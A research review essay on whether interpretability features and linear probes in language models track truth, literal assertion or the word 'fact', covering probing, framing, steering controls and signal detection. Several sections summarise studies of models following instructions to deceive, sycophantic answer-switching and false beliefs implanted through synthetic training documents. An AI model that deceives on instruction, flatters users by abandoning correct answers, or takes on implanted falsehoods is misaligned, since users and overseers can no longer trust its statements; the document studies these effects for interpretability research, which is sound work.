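In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, ethical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). For each kind except ethical, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims, half of them false. It made the false versions by adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information.

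Outside the ethical set, each claim appeared as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." True and false claims therefore had the same framing, including the word "fact", so a probe could not use the framing to tell them apart.

Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, and they transferred well among the five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims.

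Probes trained on empirical claims also ranked fictional claims correctly. One pair of fictional claims gives Captain America's real name as Steve Rogers or as Tony Stark. Captain America doesn't exist, so truth about the real world gives no basis for ranking one claim above the other. The probes seem to track agreement with what the training text says about a subject, much like the truth signal in Ravfogel and colleagues' small network. A "fact" feature that is active on the claim about Frodo could still be a truth feature in this sense.

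### True statements that count as lies

In ordinary text, a true statement is usually also what the listener wants. To separate the two, Ying and colleagues took true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell and put an instruction before them: "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." They labelled the false statements honest, because making them follows the user's instruction, and the true statements lies, because making them goes against it.

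A probe trained on ordinary claims should score near 0 on this inverted set if it tracks literal truth, and near 1 if it tracks what the user expects. The actual scores were about 0.55. Apparently the direction that separates true from false in ordinary claims tracks neither well once the model is pretending. The information is still in the activations, since a probe trained on the inverted set itself scored above 0.95.

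That probe had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. A probe that had partly learned literal truth from reversed labels would be expected to score below 0.5. With its output reversed, this one would score 0.72. So truth in ordinary claims and truth under pretence overlap somewhat, but not much.

The five kinds of probe also failed on sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. Probes trained on ordinary claims again scored about 0.55 at distinguishing these switches from cases where the user had preferred the model's original answer.

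Part of this gap comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate comparison, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but 0.62 in the chat version. A "fact" feature could also behave differently in the two versions, so testing it in one doesn't show how it behaves in the other.

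### What a joint probe can rescue

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist, but that training on a single kind of truth fails to find them. This seems reasonable for sycophancy. On the inverted set, however, a probe can only succeed by scoring true statements as lies, so the joint probe must detect something other than literal truth, closer to honesty by the standards of the context.

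It may not be a single property at all. Suppose that ordinary claims add u to the model's activations if they are true and −u if they are false, and that claims made in pretence add v or −v instead. If u and v have length 1 and are at right angles, the probe w = u − v gives

`ordinary claims: w·u = 1 for true, w·(−u) = −1 for false`

`pretence: w·v = −1 for true, w·(−v) = 1 for false`

This probe matches every label, including the inverted ones, although the model has no component that means "honest". Ying and colleagues suggest a similar possibility, that a general direction may be a sum of narrower ones, partly because the general direction worked less well for steering than most narrow ones. A joint probe trained on inverted labels is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a "fact" feature tracks truth.

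After removing the directions that worked across domains, Ying and colleagues still found others that separated true from false in a single domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. A feature might track truth only in fiction, for example, and look useless on a test about cities.

Their results also affect how to compare a feature with a probe. The ordinary cosine between two probes was near zero for most pairs, whether or not they transferred, and it explained only 56% of the variation in transfer. A weighted version explained 98%:

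`cos_Σ(d, w) = dᵀΣw / √((dᵀΣd)(wᵀΣw))`

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and weighting by Σ keeps the rest from hiding a real match. A low ordinary cosine between a "fact" feature and a truth probe is therefore weak evidence that the feature doesn't track truth, unless the weighted cosine is also low.

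### What earlier sentences do to a truth probe

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model, when it evaluates a claim, treats the text's earlier assertions as true or relies on its own assessment of them.

Each prompt gave a school science question and some relevant premises, each marked "correct" or "incorrect", followed by a proposed answer. One question asked whether New York's shortest period of daylight comes in December or June, and a premise stated that December is winter there. Marking that premise "incorrect" should have no effect if the model relied on its own assessment, but if it relied on the marks, the premise should no longer support the answer "December".

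The averages below come from a probe on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Its training data had no premises.

| Premises | Probability for answers the premises support | Probability for answers they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| marked "correct" | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| marked "incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Without premises, the average was 0.50. Marking the premises "incorrect" removed about two thirds of their effect, so the probe's output depends more on whether the text presents the premises as true than on whether the model represents them as true. Of two versions of another model, OLMo 7B, the one trained to follow instructions had a stronger tendency to treat assertions as true in its later layers. Framing can therefore affect a "fact" feature even if the feature tracks truth, as long as the framing changes the model's reasons for accepting the claim.

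Some of the premises' influence on the probe is noise. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, the probe's output moved about as much as it had with the real premises. This compares only the average size of the shifts, and the real premises did move the output in the right direction on average. Training the probe on prompts that included premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text to a little over half that of the real premises. A test of framing should therefore include an irrelevant control, such as "Experts have confirmed that the museum is open" before the claim about Paris.

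They also pushed the model's representations of premises marked "correct" towards falsity along the probe's direction. This lowered the probability of the answers those premises supported by at most about ten percentage points, so the direction seems to play some part in how the model gets from premises to conclusions.

Longer contexts can have larger effects. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This mostly happens to information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts tend to keep their status. The paper suggests that the model may be taking on a role that the conversation cues.

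Models also differ in how often they go along with a falsehood stated as fact. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, gave models paragraphs that asserted something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then had them choose between the paragraph's answer and the true one. With no instruction to rely on the paragraph, Mistral 7B chose the false answer 90% of the time, while Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 Turbo did so 1% of the time. These models are old, and the test measured answers, not activations. But the models differed so much that a result about framing in one may not hold in another.

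### Instructions to deceive

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoder features as well as probes. They asked models to judge statements "True" or "False" under an honest, a neutral or a deceptive instruction. The deceptive instruction told the model that it was a dishonest assistant and should assess the statement incorrectly.

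Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct largely followed the deceptive instructions, and its accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%. On the same statements, Mistral 7B was still right 92% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 79%. Long and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their claim that all the models they tested readily followed these instructions.

They trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. Probe accuracy was high in all three conditions and peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. They infer that the model preserves the truth signal and reverses its answer in later layers.

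The probes can't establish that the truth signal stays intact under the deceptive instruction. The required answer there is the opposite of the truth, so a probe can predict it by learning the truth direction with its sign reversed. But because the activations come from the last position before the answer, a probe can do equally well by reading an answer that the model has already reversed. Applying the honest-condition probe to the deceptive condition without retraining it could separate these explanations. The probe should still give the true answer if the truth signal is intact, and the false one if the model has already reversed its answer.

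The feature results show more clearly where the instruction has an effect. For each instruction, Long and colleagues averaged every feature's activation over a dataset, then compared the resulting vectors. The vectors for the honest and neutral instructions were nearly the same at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In Llama, the vectors for the deceptive instruction moved sharply away from the other two between layers 10 and 16, and the distance was largest at layer 16. In Gemma, it was largest at layer 21.

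At those depths, a few features were active mostly under one of the two instructions. In Llama, one feature in layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, and one in layer 32 was active mostly under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues describe these as deception-associated features that suppress the truth signal or amplify the deceptive answer.

A simpler explanation is that the features detect the instruction. The average for each instruction includes both true and false statements, so a feature can differ between the averages without carrying any information about which statements are true. It might respond to the demand for a wrong answer, or only to words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly". The same problem would apply to a "fact" feature that stopped activating under a deceptive instruction. To test whether it tracks truth, a researcher would need to compare its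 activation on true and false statements separately under each instruction.

A disagreement between a truth probe and a model's answer isn't by itself a sign of deception. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Most disagreements arose because the probe or the model was unsure. Only one of three question sets had many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong.

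### Probes that found an opinion

Researchers met this confusion between truth and someone's view of it early on, when they tried to find a truth direction without labels. The best-known method was contrast-consistent search, from Burns and colleagues. It takes each statement in an affirmed version, with activations x⁺, and a denied version, with activations x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

`[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²`

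The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. The hope was that truth would be the property that satisfies both terms.

A probe can have zero loss without tracking truth, because any probe that gives 1 to one version of each statement and 0 to the other has zero loss. Suppose each text mentions whether a person named Alice agrees with the statement. A probe that gives 1 to whichever version Alice accepts has zero loss, even if she is always wrong. So does a probe that gives 1 to the affirmed version when the text contains some arbitrary word, and to the denied version when it doesn't.

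Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's conditions in this way. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found the most prominent feature in the activations, such as a stated opinion or an arbitrary word, instead of the model's knowledge. The researchers expect future unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

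Sparse autoencoders are also unsupervised, but they learn thousands of features at once, so they can learn a feature for a prominent opinion and still learn one for truth. The risk comes later, when someone picks a feature because it responds strongly to passages about facts. That feature may track the passages' framing, which may be the most prominent thing they share.

### What the phrase "factually true" draws out

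Framing can also help to extract what a model knows. *Truth in Contrast*, from October 2026, compares how probable a statement is after a preamble that calls it "factually true" with how probable it is after one that calls it "factually false". For a statement y, the score is

`E(y) = log P(y | "true" preamble) − log P(y | "false" preamble)`

The method divides the score by the statement's length in tokens and averages it over the five pairs of preambles. A rare name or an awkward phrase should lower both probabilities by a similar amount, so its effect should mostly cancel, leaving the difference made by the preamble.

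The results on translations of the same true and false statements were moderate. These are AUROC scores:

| Method | English | Hindi | Average over eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between preambles | 0.778 | 0.581 | 0.689 |
| Asking the model whether the statement is true | 0.744 | 0.640 | 0.694 |
| Log-probability with no preamble | 0.725 | 0.550 | 0.644 |

In English, the preambles improve on plausibility alone by only about 0.05, and averaged over all the languages they do no better than asking the model directly. Still, the phrase "factually true" shifts the model's predictions towards claims that are actually true, presumably because text that follows such phrases in training is more often true.

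This suggests that an assertion feature could play a role that none of the three readings describes. A feature that detects "factually true" in the preamble could help the model predict a true statement next. It would then affect how the model uses its knowledge, but would be just as active when the statement turned out to be false.

### When repeated assertion becomes belief

Training can present a claim thousands of times, rather than once as in a prompt. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that treated false claims as true, ordinary truth probes classed most of those claims as true. The model may have come to believe them, or it may only have learned that text treats them as established.

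In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false claims inside a tag labelled "facts" in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. To see how the model represented the claims, they used a Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. The lens refines the calculation behind promoted tokens by applying a learned matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers before reading off the tokens.

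In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag contained a false claim than when it contained no claim, so calling the claim a fact did not suppress them. In models trained on 10,000 documents asserting one falsehood, the signal for that falsehood was about as low as for true facts. These models still showed the signal for other false claims, so they had not stopped representing falsity altogether.

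The lens is limited as evidence because it is used to look for signs of falsity, and their absence isn't quite the same as a representation of truth. Sutradhar and Roger also fitted it to the original model, so it may miss the same signal in a retrained one. And training on one falsehood did make these models worse at telling real entities from invented ones.

Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of each training document, saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened implanted beliefs in the most egregious falsehoods but made no difference for more plausible ones. The researchers suggest that for egregious claims, the training may affect something like role-play instead of how the model ordinarily states facts.

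Sutradhar and Roger then trained a model to treat the tag itself as reliable. They used documents about roughly a thousand claims, mostly false, and put each document's claim in the tag before the text. When the tag contained a false claim that was not in the training data, the falsity signal nearly vanished. The same kind of claim outside the tag produced a stronger signal, though still weaker than in the original model. The retrained model also used the new claims in reasoning, such as estimates that depended on them indirectly. But it abandoned them more easily under user pressure than models trained on a single falsehood abandoned theirs.

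In this model, the assertion reading and the truth reading become harder to tell apart. If a label reliably accompanied claims that the training text treats as true, the model may use the label to infer what is true. A genuine truth feature could then be active on a false claim because of how the claim is framed. Ordinary models may have learned weaker versions of the same rule for encyclopedias or for phrases such as "experts have confirmed".

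Implanted facts could also be used to test a "fact" feature directly. Researchers would measure the feature on the plain sentence "Cakes normally bake at 450°F" before and after training. The sentence contains no word for "fact" and no sign that anyone has checked it. If the feature is inactive before training and active afterwards, the change must come from what the model has learned about cakes. Neither the lexical nor the assertion reading predicts such a change. The researchers would have to confirm that the autoencoder still reconstructs the retrained model's activations well, and that the feature stays inactive on false sentences that the training documents never mentioned.

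## What steering can and cannot prove

In steering, a researcher changes the feature and looks at what the model writes, whereas the tests so far change a text and measure the feature. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use calls for the kind of evidence steering provides. But steering can have striking effects that have nothing to do with truth. With a "fact" feature, the most likely such effect is that its direction simply raises the score of the word "fact".

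### Four ways to intervene

Below, h is the residual-stream vector at one token, d is the feature's direction, f is the feature's activation, and c is the value to which clamping sets f. For swapping, p and p′ are two different prompts.

`add: h ← h + αd`

`clamp: h ← h + (c − f)d`

`ablate: h ← h − f d`

`swap: h(p) ← h(p′)`

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp a feature by running h through the autoencoder, recording the reconstruction error, changing one activation, decoding the result and adding the error back. Everything except the edited feature cancels, which leaves the formula above. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pass on the edited reconstruction without adding the error back. The model then also loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so the right baseline for that method is a reconstruction with no edit.

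Ablation clamps a feature's activation at zero, so it does nothing on tokens where the feature is already inactive. A gentler version, mean ablation, replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps what the prompts have in common, such as grammar, and removes what distinguishes them.

Swapping, also called activation patching, takes a vector from one run of the model and inserts it into another. If p is "Paris is in Japan" and p′ is "Paris is in France", the swap carries over everything that differs at that point. To swap only the part along the feature's direction, with d scaled to length 1, the researcher uses

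`h(p) ← h(p) + [(h(p′) − h(p))·d] d`

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use such interventions on GPT-2 small to test separately whether an autoencoder's reconstruction is sufficient and whether it is necessary for the model to complete a sentence correctly. Their sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They test sufficiency by keeping only the reconstruction and checking whether the model still prefers "Mary" to "John". They test necessity by removing the reconstruction, leaving the average activation and the error in place, and checking whether the preference disappears. They measure the gap between the two names' scores, so they can detect effects too small to change the model's answer.

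Most steering demonstrations only amplify a feature. This can show that the feature is able to change the output, but showing that the model depends on the feature requires ablating it.

### The direct route to the word "fact"

Suppose a researcher adds αd in one of the middle layers. Layers only ever add to the residual stream, so αd is still there at the end. Later layers also read it, and what they add changes in response. Call that change r(α). Leaving aside the final normalisation, the score of a token t changes by

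`Δscore(t) = α w_t·d + w_t·r(α)`

where w_t is the row of the output matrix for t. The first term is the direct path, which is just α times the token's entry in the feature's list of promoted tokens. If that list consists of forms of "fact", the direct path raises the score of "fact" by the same amount on every prompt. It can't depend on whether a claim is true, because neither w_t nor d depends on the claim.

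Raising the score for "fact" makes the model write phrases like "The fact is that" more often. In ordinary text, that phrase is usually followed by a flat assertion, so the model's continuation sounds more certain. A reader may conclude that the feature controls factuality, even though the model makes the same claim as before, whether or not it is true.

Steering a model to write phrases like "factually true" (from *Truth in Contrast*) might also make its next claim slightly more accurate. Typing the phrase into the prompt might do the same, so the improvement would not prove that the feature tracks truth rather than words.

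Two tests can separate the two paths. Adding αd after the last layer leaves only the direct path, since no later layer can process it. Adding αd at the usual layer and subtracting it after the last one leaves only the effect of the layers in between. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the scores of possible answers at the next token, with and without steering. This also helps, because the model hasn't yet generated any words that could influence the result.

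Some evidence suggests that the paths behave differently. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared the changes that steering vectors for reasoning caused when added at different layers. The changes from all layers but the last were fairly similar, with cosines of at least 0.75, but the change from the last layer had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. In a case study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined how attention passes on a steering effect. Attention determines which earlier tokens to draw on and, separately, what information to copy from them. Freezing the choice of tokens at every layer reduced performance by only 8.83%, so the steering seems to have worked mainly by changing what attention copied.

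Even an effect that passes through later layers may not involve truth. In GPT-2 small, the features for "the fact that" promote words that could begin or follow the clause it introduces. Amplifying a "fact" feature may lead later layers to prepare for the grammar of such a clause.

### What each reading predicts

| Measurement | Lexical reading | Assertion reading | Truth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
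| Use of the word "fact", feature amplified | rises | rises, along with "confirmed" and "proven" | no particular change |
| Confident tone, feature amplified | rises only with the word | rises even without the word | may rise |
| Accuracy of free text, feature amplified | little change | little change, or more confident errors | hard to predict |
| True/false judgments, feature amplified | no change | more claims of both kinds judged true | more claims of both kinds judged true |
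| True/false judgments, feature removed | no change | little change on plain claims | true and false become harder to tell apart |

Amplifying the feature can't show whether it tracks truth or only assertion. If the feature marks claims as true, amplifying it on every claim would mark the false ones as true as well, so we shouldn't expect the model to become more truthful. Amplifying an assertion feature could have the same effect, by making every claim look established.

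Removing the feature is more informative than adding a constant to it, which preserves the difference in its activation between true and false claims. If the model uses this feature to tell true claims from false ones, removing it should make them harder to tell apart. Clamping it at any fixed value should too, because the feature would then be the same on both kinds of claim. If removing it has no effect, other features may carry the same information, so the researcher should also try removing a whole group of related features.

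Pushing a feature below its normal level can show that it is lexical, tracking a word's spelling rather than its meaning. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B that is labeled "references to coffee" but also activates on "coffin". They prompted the model with the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it wrote words with a similar meaning, such as "casket". If a "fact" feature is lexical, suppressing it should similarly make the model switch to "truth" or "reality" while making the same claims.

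When a model judges claims true or false, steering with a feature that promotes the token "true" will produce more "true" answers by the direct path alone, even if the model's judgment of the claims doesn't change. The researcher can avoid this by asking for K if a claim is true and V if it is false, then swapping the letters on half of the prompts. Any boost the feature gives to K then counts towards "true" on one half and "false" on the other, so it roughly cancels.

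### More "true" answers without better judgment

Suppose a model judges 100 true and 100 false claims in this way, before and after a researcher adds the direction of a "fact" feature. These numbers are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims judged true | 69% | 84% |
| False claims judged true | 16% | 31% |
| Overall accuracy | 76.5% | 76.5% |

Accuracy rose from 69% to 84% on true claims but fell by 15 points on false claims, so testing only true claims would have shown only the improvement.

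Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a willingness to answer "true" from an ability to tell true from false. It treats the model as giving each claim a score and answering "true" when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the scores for each kind of claim form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves, called d′, measures discrimination:

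`d′ = z(share of true claims judged true) − z(share of false claims judged true)`

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here it gives

`before: 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5`

`after: 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5`

Steering has added half a standard deviation to every score, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The model answers "true" more often but is no more accurate at distinguishing true statements from false ones. If discrimination had improved, the model might have answered "true" to 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones, for a d′ of 2.0. Removing a real truth feature might move those shares to 60% and 40%, for a d′ of about 0.5.

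Researchers who can see the token scores don't need the bell curves, because they can subtract the score for "false" from the score for "true" on each claim and compute the AUROC from the differences. If steering adds the same amount to every difference, the order of the claims doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. The AUROC also works when steering is so strong that the model answers "true" to nearly every claim, which leaves too few other answers to estimate d′ reliably.

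### Controls

An effect of steering counts as evidence about a particular feature only if other explanations fail.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of that size would do the same |
| A direction for the word "fact" alone | The effect needs nothing beyond the word |
| Unrelated features from the same layer | Any feature would do the same |
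| Several strengths, in both directions | The result depends on one lucky setting |
| Checks that the text stays coherent | The answers changed because the model broke down |

Random directions are the weakest of these controls. Activations vary along relatively few dimensions, so a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary, and later layers may barely respond to it. Unrelated features are a stronger control because the autoencoder uses their directions to reconstruct real activations.

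A researcher can compute a word direction by subtracting the mean activation for sentences without "it is a fact that" from the mean for sentences with it, where half the sentences in each group are true. If steering with this direction shifts the model's judgments as much as steering with the feature does, the feature's effect gives no reason to think that the feature represents truth. The researcher can also remove the word direction from the feature's direction and check whether any effect remains.

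A positive control is just as useful. Makelov and colleagues compare autoencoder features with directions computed from known labels for the same task. A similar test for truth would intervene along a truth direction computed from labeled statements, at the same layer as the "fact" feature. If that doesn't change the model's judgments either, the "fact" feature's failure to change them at that layer is uninformative.

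Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why a single strength can mislead. In their simplified model, one unit of steering raises the score of each token t by a fixed amount m_t, so the token's probability becomes

`p(t | α) = p(t) exp(α m_t) / Σ_s p(s) exp(α m_s)`

As the steering strength α grows, most tokens provably become more likely, peak and then become less likely. A token gains probability only while its m_t is above the average m of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average keeps rising because tokens with large m take up a growing share of the probability, so only the tokens with the largest m gain at every strength.

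Suppose "fact" starts at 1% with an m of 2, "facts" starts at 0.1% with an m of 3, and every other token has an m of 0. The probability of "fact" reaches 28% at a strength of 2 and about 35% at 2.5, but it drops to 6% at 5, where "facts" has nearly all the probability. A researcher who tried only a strength of 5 would badly underestimate the effect on "fact". The theory assumes that each context involves a single concept, which isn't true of real text, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that experiments on eleven language models support its predictions.

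### When a swap misleads

Swapping along a single direction can create an effect that the model would never produce by itself. Suppose that true and false claims differ by an amount g along a direction u, and that no later layer reads u. Another direction v, at right angles to u, strongly affects the answer but is the same for true and false claims. Now take a feature that points halfway between them, along (u + v)/√2. Swapping along this direction from a true claim to a false one changes the false claim's vector by

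`(g/√2) · (u + v)/√2 = (g/2)u + (g/2)v`

The first part does nothing, while the second changes the answer even though v never carried any information about truth. The feature would appear to meet both requirements for a truth representation, because it correlates with truth and the swap changes the model's judgment.

Swapping the whole vector adds g times u and nothing along v, so the answer stays the same. When a swap along one direction changes the answer but the full swap does not, the effect is probably an artefact.

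Even a direction that the model uses for truth will usually have some part that doesn't affect later layers, so finding such a part isn't enough to dismiss a steering result. The important test is whether the model's activations for true and false claims normally differ along the part that does affect later layers.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature that detects a concept well may be poor at making the model produce it. Arad and colleagues measured these two roles separately for 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the input score, they took the tokens that activate a feature most and calculated what share of them were also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how far its promoted tokens rose in the model's predictions.

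Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, while the last third showed the reverse. In the middle, both were low. One feature in layer 8, for instance, detected the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no useful effect, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero but worked well for steering text towards hair. When its strength was set too high, the model produced only the word "hair".

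Feature 9287, whose promoted tokens are all forms of "fact", is in layer 9 of Gemma-2-2B, in the first half of the model's 26 layers. If it follows the general pattern, it mainly detects the word and would be hard to steer with. Amplifying it might produce a string of "that that that". If the model's judgments didn't change, we would then learn little about what the feature represents.

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the average number of promoted tokens in the steered texts rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random selections of the same size brought no significant improvement. Selecting by output score is a sensible way to choose features for controlling a model but a bad one for studying truth, because both the selection and the measure of success depend on promoted tokens. A feature that only made the model write "fact" would score extremely well.

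*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of detection and steering. It tested several methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma 2 features on Neuronpedia. For steering, a language model gave each output three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

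| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but not steering. A "fact" feature could therefore pass every test in the earlier sections and still fail to steer the model. A feature could also fail those tests and still score well on steering, because a judge who looks for the concept of facts would reward a model that merely keeps mentioning them.

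Part of the explanation may be that a feature tracks a label without helping to produce the behavior the label specifies. Suppose a prompt contains "confidence: 0.9" and a feature's activation closely follows the number. Changing that feature may not change the model's tone if other, later features produce the confident wording.

### How much of the failure is due to labels

Wu and colleagues concede that their results partly reflect poor labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by replacing the labels with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched the tags with features of Gemma-2-9B and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 for this model in the original benchmark.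 Random features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as before.

So the original result was too pessimistic, at least for topics such as baseball, though it is less clear by how much. The new concepts were simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them and stayed ahead of steering. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that features nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, which hadn't happened with the old labels. They themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage". But a text can include a topic just by mentioning it, so success at adding topics is weak evidence that a feature can change which claims a model accepts.

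A clear label does not guarantee a useful feature either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three models and ranked them twice, by how well labels predicted their features' activity and by how well the features steered. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half, was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

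Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. With these features, steering worked much better and the correlation fell to about zero. The comparison is between whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show how well a single feature's label predicts its effect. Still, the result suggests that a convincing label such as "statements asserting a particular reality or fact" is weak evidence that amplifying the feature will have the effect the label describes.

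### Fragile effects

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results using Llama-3.1-8B and public autoencoders, and the basic effects replicated. Amplifying a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other features had less consistent effects. At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at a strength of 5 but tea at 6, and by 8 the output was becoming ungrammatical.

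The researchers also had trouble telling similar features apart. Five features in layer 18 have labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each feature, they wrote ten terms that should activate it more than the other four. Only two of the features were the most active of the five on their own terms. Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee", yet they activate on different words and have different effects when amplified. Neuronpedia's many features for "fact" and "the fact that" could easily differ in the same way, so a result for one may not hold for the rest.

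Each steered text is a single continuation of 70 tokens, and the switch from baseball to soccer may just be the model giving a different answer after a small disturbance. Estimating how often these effects occur would require repeating each setting many times.

Studies also disagree about which layer is best to steer. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers and had little influence in late ones, whereas Arad and colleagues found the highest output scores in late layers. This may be partly because activations grow with depth, which makes a fixed push relatively smaller in later layers, while Arad and colleagues scale their push to the activations in the prompt. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering changed answers from "London" to "Paris" at a layer chosen by reading the concept through the output matrix, but had no effect at the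 middle layer in either of the two models tested.

With so many features, layers and strengths available, someone who tries enough combinations will probably find one that seems to make a model more truthful. Researchers should therefore choose the combination using one set of claims and test it on another, as Wu and colleagues did when choosing steering strengths.

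## What interventions on truth, deception and knowledge features found

The published interventions closest to this question steered truth directions learned from labels, features labelled as deception, and features that respond to familiar names. None steered a feature for "fact", so their results apply to such a feature only by analogy.

### Changing the verdict on a statement

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tried to make LLaMA-2 models label false statements true and true statements false. They learned directions from statements about cities or numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where a direction that represented only geography should have failed. Each prompt contained two labelled examples, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:", which the model had to complete with "TRUE" or "FALSE".

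The researchers added the direction at the end of the new statement, over its last word and punctuation. They set its length so that, by the probe's own measure, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. To score the effect they used D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE":

`effect = (D_false after steering − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)`

Suppose D averages 0.8 on true statements and −0.8 on false ones, and steering raises the average on false statements to 0.5. The effect is 1.3/1.6, or about 0.81. An effect of 1 means that the steered model labels false statements as true as confidently as it normally does true ones. The effect of steering the model to label true statements as false is calculated the same way.

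| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated city statements | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Plain and negated city statements | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" statements | difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
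| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

This is a clear case of a direction learned on one subject changing a model's true-or-false judgments on another, although the models are old. Logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about as well as difference-of-means probes, but the logistic regression directions had much less effect in the smaller model.

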